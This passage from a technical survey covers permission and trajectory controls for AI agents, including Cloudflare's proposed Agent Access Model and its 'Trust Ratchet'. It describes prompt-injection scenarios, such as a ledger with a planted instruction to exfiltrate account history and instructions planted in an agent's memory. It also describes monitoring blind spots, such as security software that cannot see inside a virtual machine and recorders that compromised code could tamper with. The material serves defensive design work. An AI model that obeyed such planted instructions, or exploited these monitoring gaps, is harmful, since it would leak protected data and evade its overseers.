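Trajectory gates need the most stored information, and a full record of an agent's work contains the sensitive data that the gate is meant to protect. Kaptein and colleagues suggest storing basic facts, such as which rule applied, separately from the contents of files and messages. More people can then use the facts for audits, while only investigators can read the contents.

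They also recommend running new rules in a mode that records what the gate would have refused without refusing it. This reveals many false refusals before they interrupt anyone's work, but the new rules provide no protection during the trial.

### Isolation and visibility

A strong sandbox can make a trajectory gate less effective. Many companies install endpoint security software, which monitors the programs on each computer for signs of an attack. Anthropic reports that corporate security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor what Claude Cowork was doing. The software showed Cowork's virtual machine as a single process and couldn't monitor the programs inside it.

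Anthropic's remedy is to let administrators retrieve event logs afterward, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring. A log retrieved an hour later can help explain a theft, but a trajectory gate needs the information before the next action.

A recorder inside the virtual machine would capture more detail, but code that took over the guest could tamper with it, as it could with Cowork's inner proxy. A recorder at the boundary is safer from tampering but misses activity that stays inside the machine. Using both is sensible, with more trust placed in the outer one.

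Freshness and trajectory checks can also interfere with each other. In Zhu and Wang's system, a ticket is valid only while the history remains the same, so each completed action invalidates every waiting ticket that relied on the earlier history. This prevents the system from sending a message based on an outdated history, but it slows parallel work.

### The Agent Access Model

The Agent Access Model is a framework proposed by Cloudflare, whose *Everything we launched during Agents Week* lists it under August 5, 2026. Its main rule, according to Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, is to "authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state." It therefore combines a permission gate with a trajectory gate.

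Before a task starts, the system determines the agent's maximum permissions. It takes the permissions in an approved template for that kind of task and keeps only those that the person or system starting the task also has. The data owner's rules can reduce them further. The agent receives a credential that expires with the task. A stolen credential doesn't work without a separate key, which the harness holds. The harness checks tool calls, and a separate network control checks connections.

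The trajectory part is called the Trust Ratchet. Certain events, such as reading protected data, remove some of the task's remaining permissions. Let Cₜ be the permissions left after step t. Then:

C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ ⊇ …

Progent has a similar guarantee between approved expansions, but the Trust Ratchet doesn't allow expansions during a task. Even a person can't restore permissions it has removed, so work that needs them has to start as a new task with its own authorization.

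Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It downloads a report from a payment processor, compares it with two internal ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team's channel. It can also open support cases with the processor.

| Stage | Processor's report | Support cases | Two ledgers | Finance channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report arrives | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Summary only |
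| After the report arrives | Refused | Refused | Allowed | Summary only |

The harness withholds the report from the agent until every enforcement point has discarded its old decisions and confirmed that the new restrictions are in force. The network control must also close or recheck open connections first.

One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries, but the harness refuses because the task no longer has that permission. The summary can't carry the history either, because it contains only a status and totals in a fixed format, with no free text.

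This design also addresses when to clear an agent's history. A new task starts with its own permissions, but any protected data passed to it keeps its classification unless an authorized step lowers it. The system also checks restored memory before the task begins. Anthropic has warned that an instruction planted in an agent's memory comes back every time the agent starts, so a gate that ignored memory would miss it.

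Silverlock covers freshness less fully. Credentials expire quickly, and enforcement points must have the latest restrictions, but Silverlock doesn't separately require a check before each action that outside approvals are still valid. In the failing-test example, the agent might still install the library after the security team withdrew its approval, unless the owner's rules included that check. The ten-minute task limits how long the agent could act on a withdrawn approval but doesn't prevent it from doing so.

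Silverlock acknowledges several other limits. A broad rule will block harmless work, and data can still leak through a compromised destination or a route outside the controls. The harness and network also depend on the same policy and task state, so the shared system has to block actions when it fails. An agent that serves several people is even harder to secure. If Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob isn't, the agent has to keep those figures out of its answers to Bob, and Silverlock doesn't think current technology can enforce this end to end.

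The evidence for the Agent Access Model is a detailed design and a worked example. Silverlock reports no measurements of attack success rate, utility, false refusals or delay. Existing standards cover parts of the credential system, but not the Trust Ratchet or the coordination between harness and network. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells the kind of platform that could run these controls.

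Cloudflare does use related controls itself. *WriteGuard* describes restrictions on changes made through MCP servers. The company built these restrictions before giving its own employees' agents wider write access, and customers can now try them in a private beta. Using these controls suggests that Cloudflare takes the problem seriously, but it doesn't test the Trust Ratchet.

Google's *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) also proposes judging each action separately, whether a person or an agent takes it. Silverlock contrasts its use of AI reasoning for each decision with Cloudflare's emphasis on reducing what the agent can do. Google's *Going Beyond Zero* reports that early internal deployments have improved the detection of access abuse. This is some evidence from practice, but without figures it can't show which approach works better.
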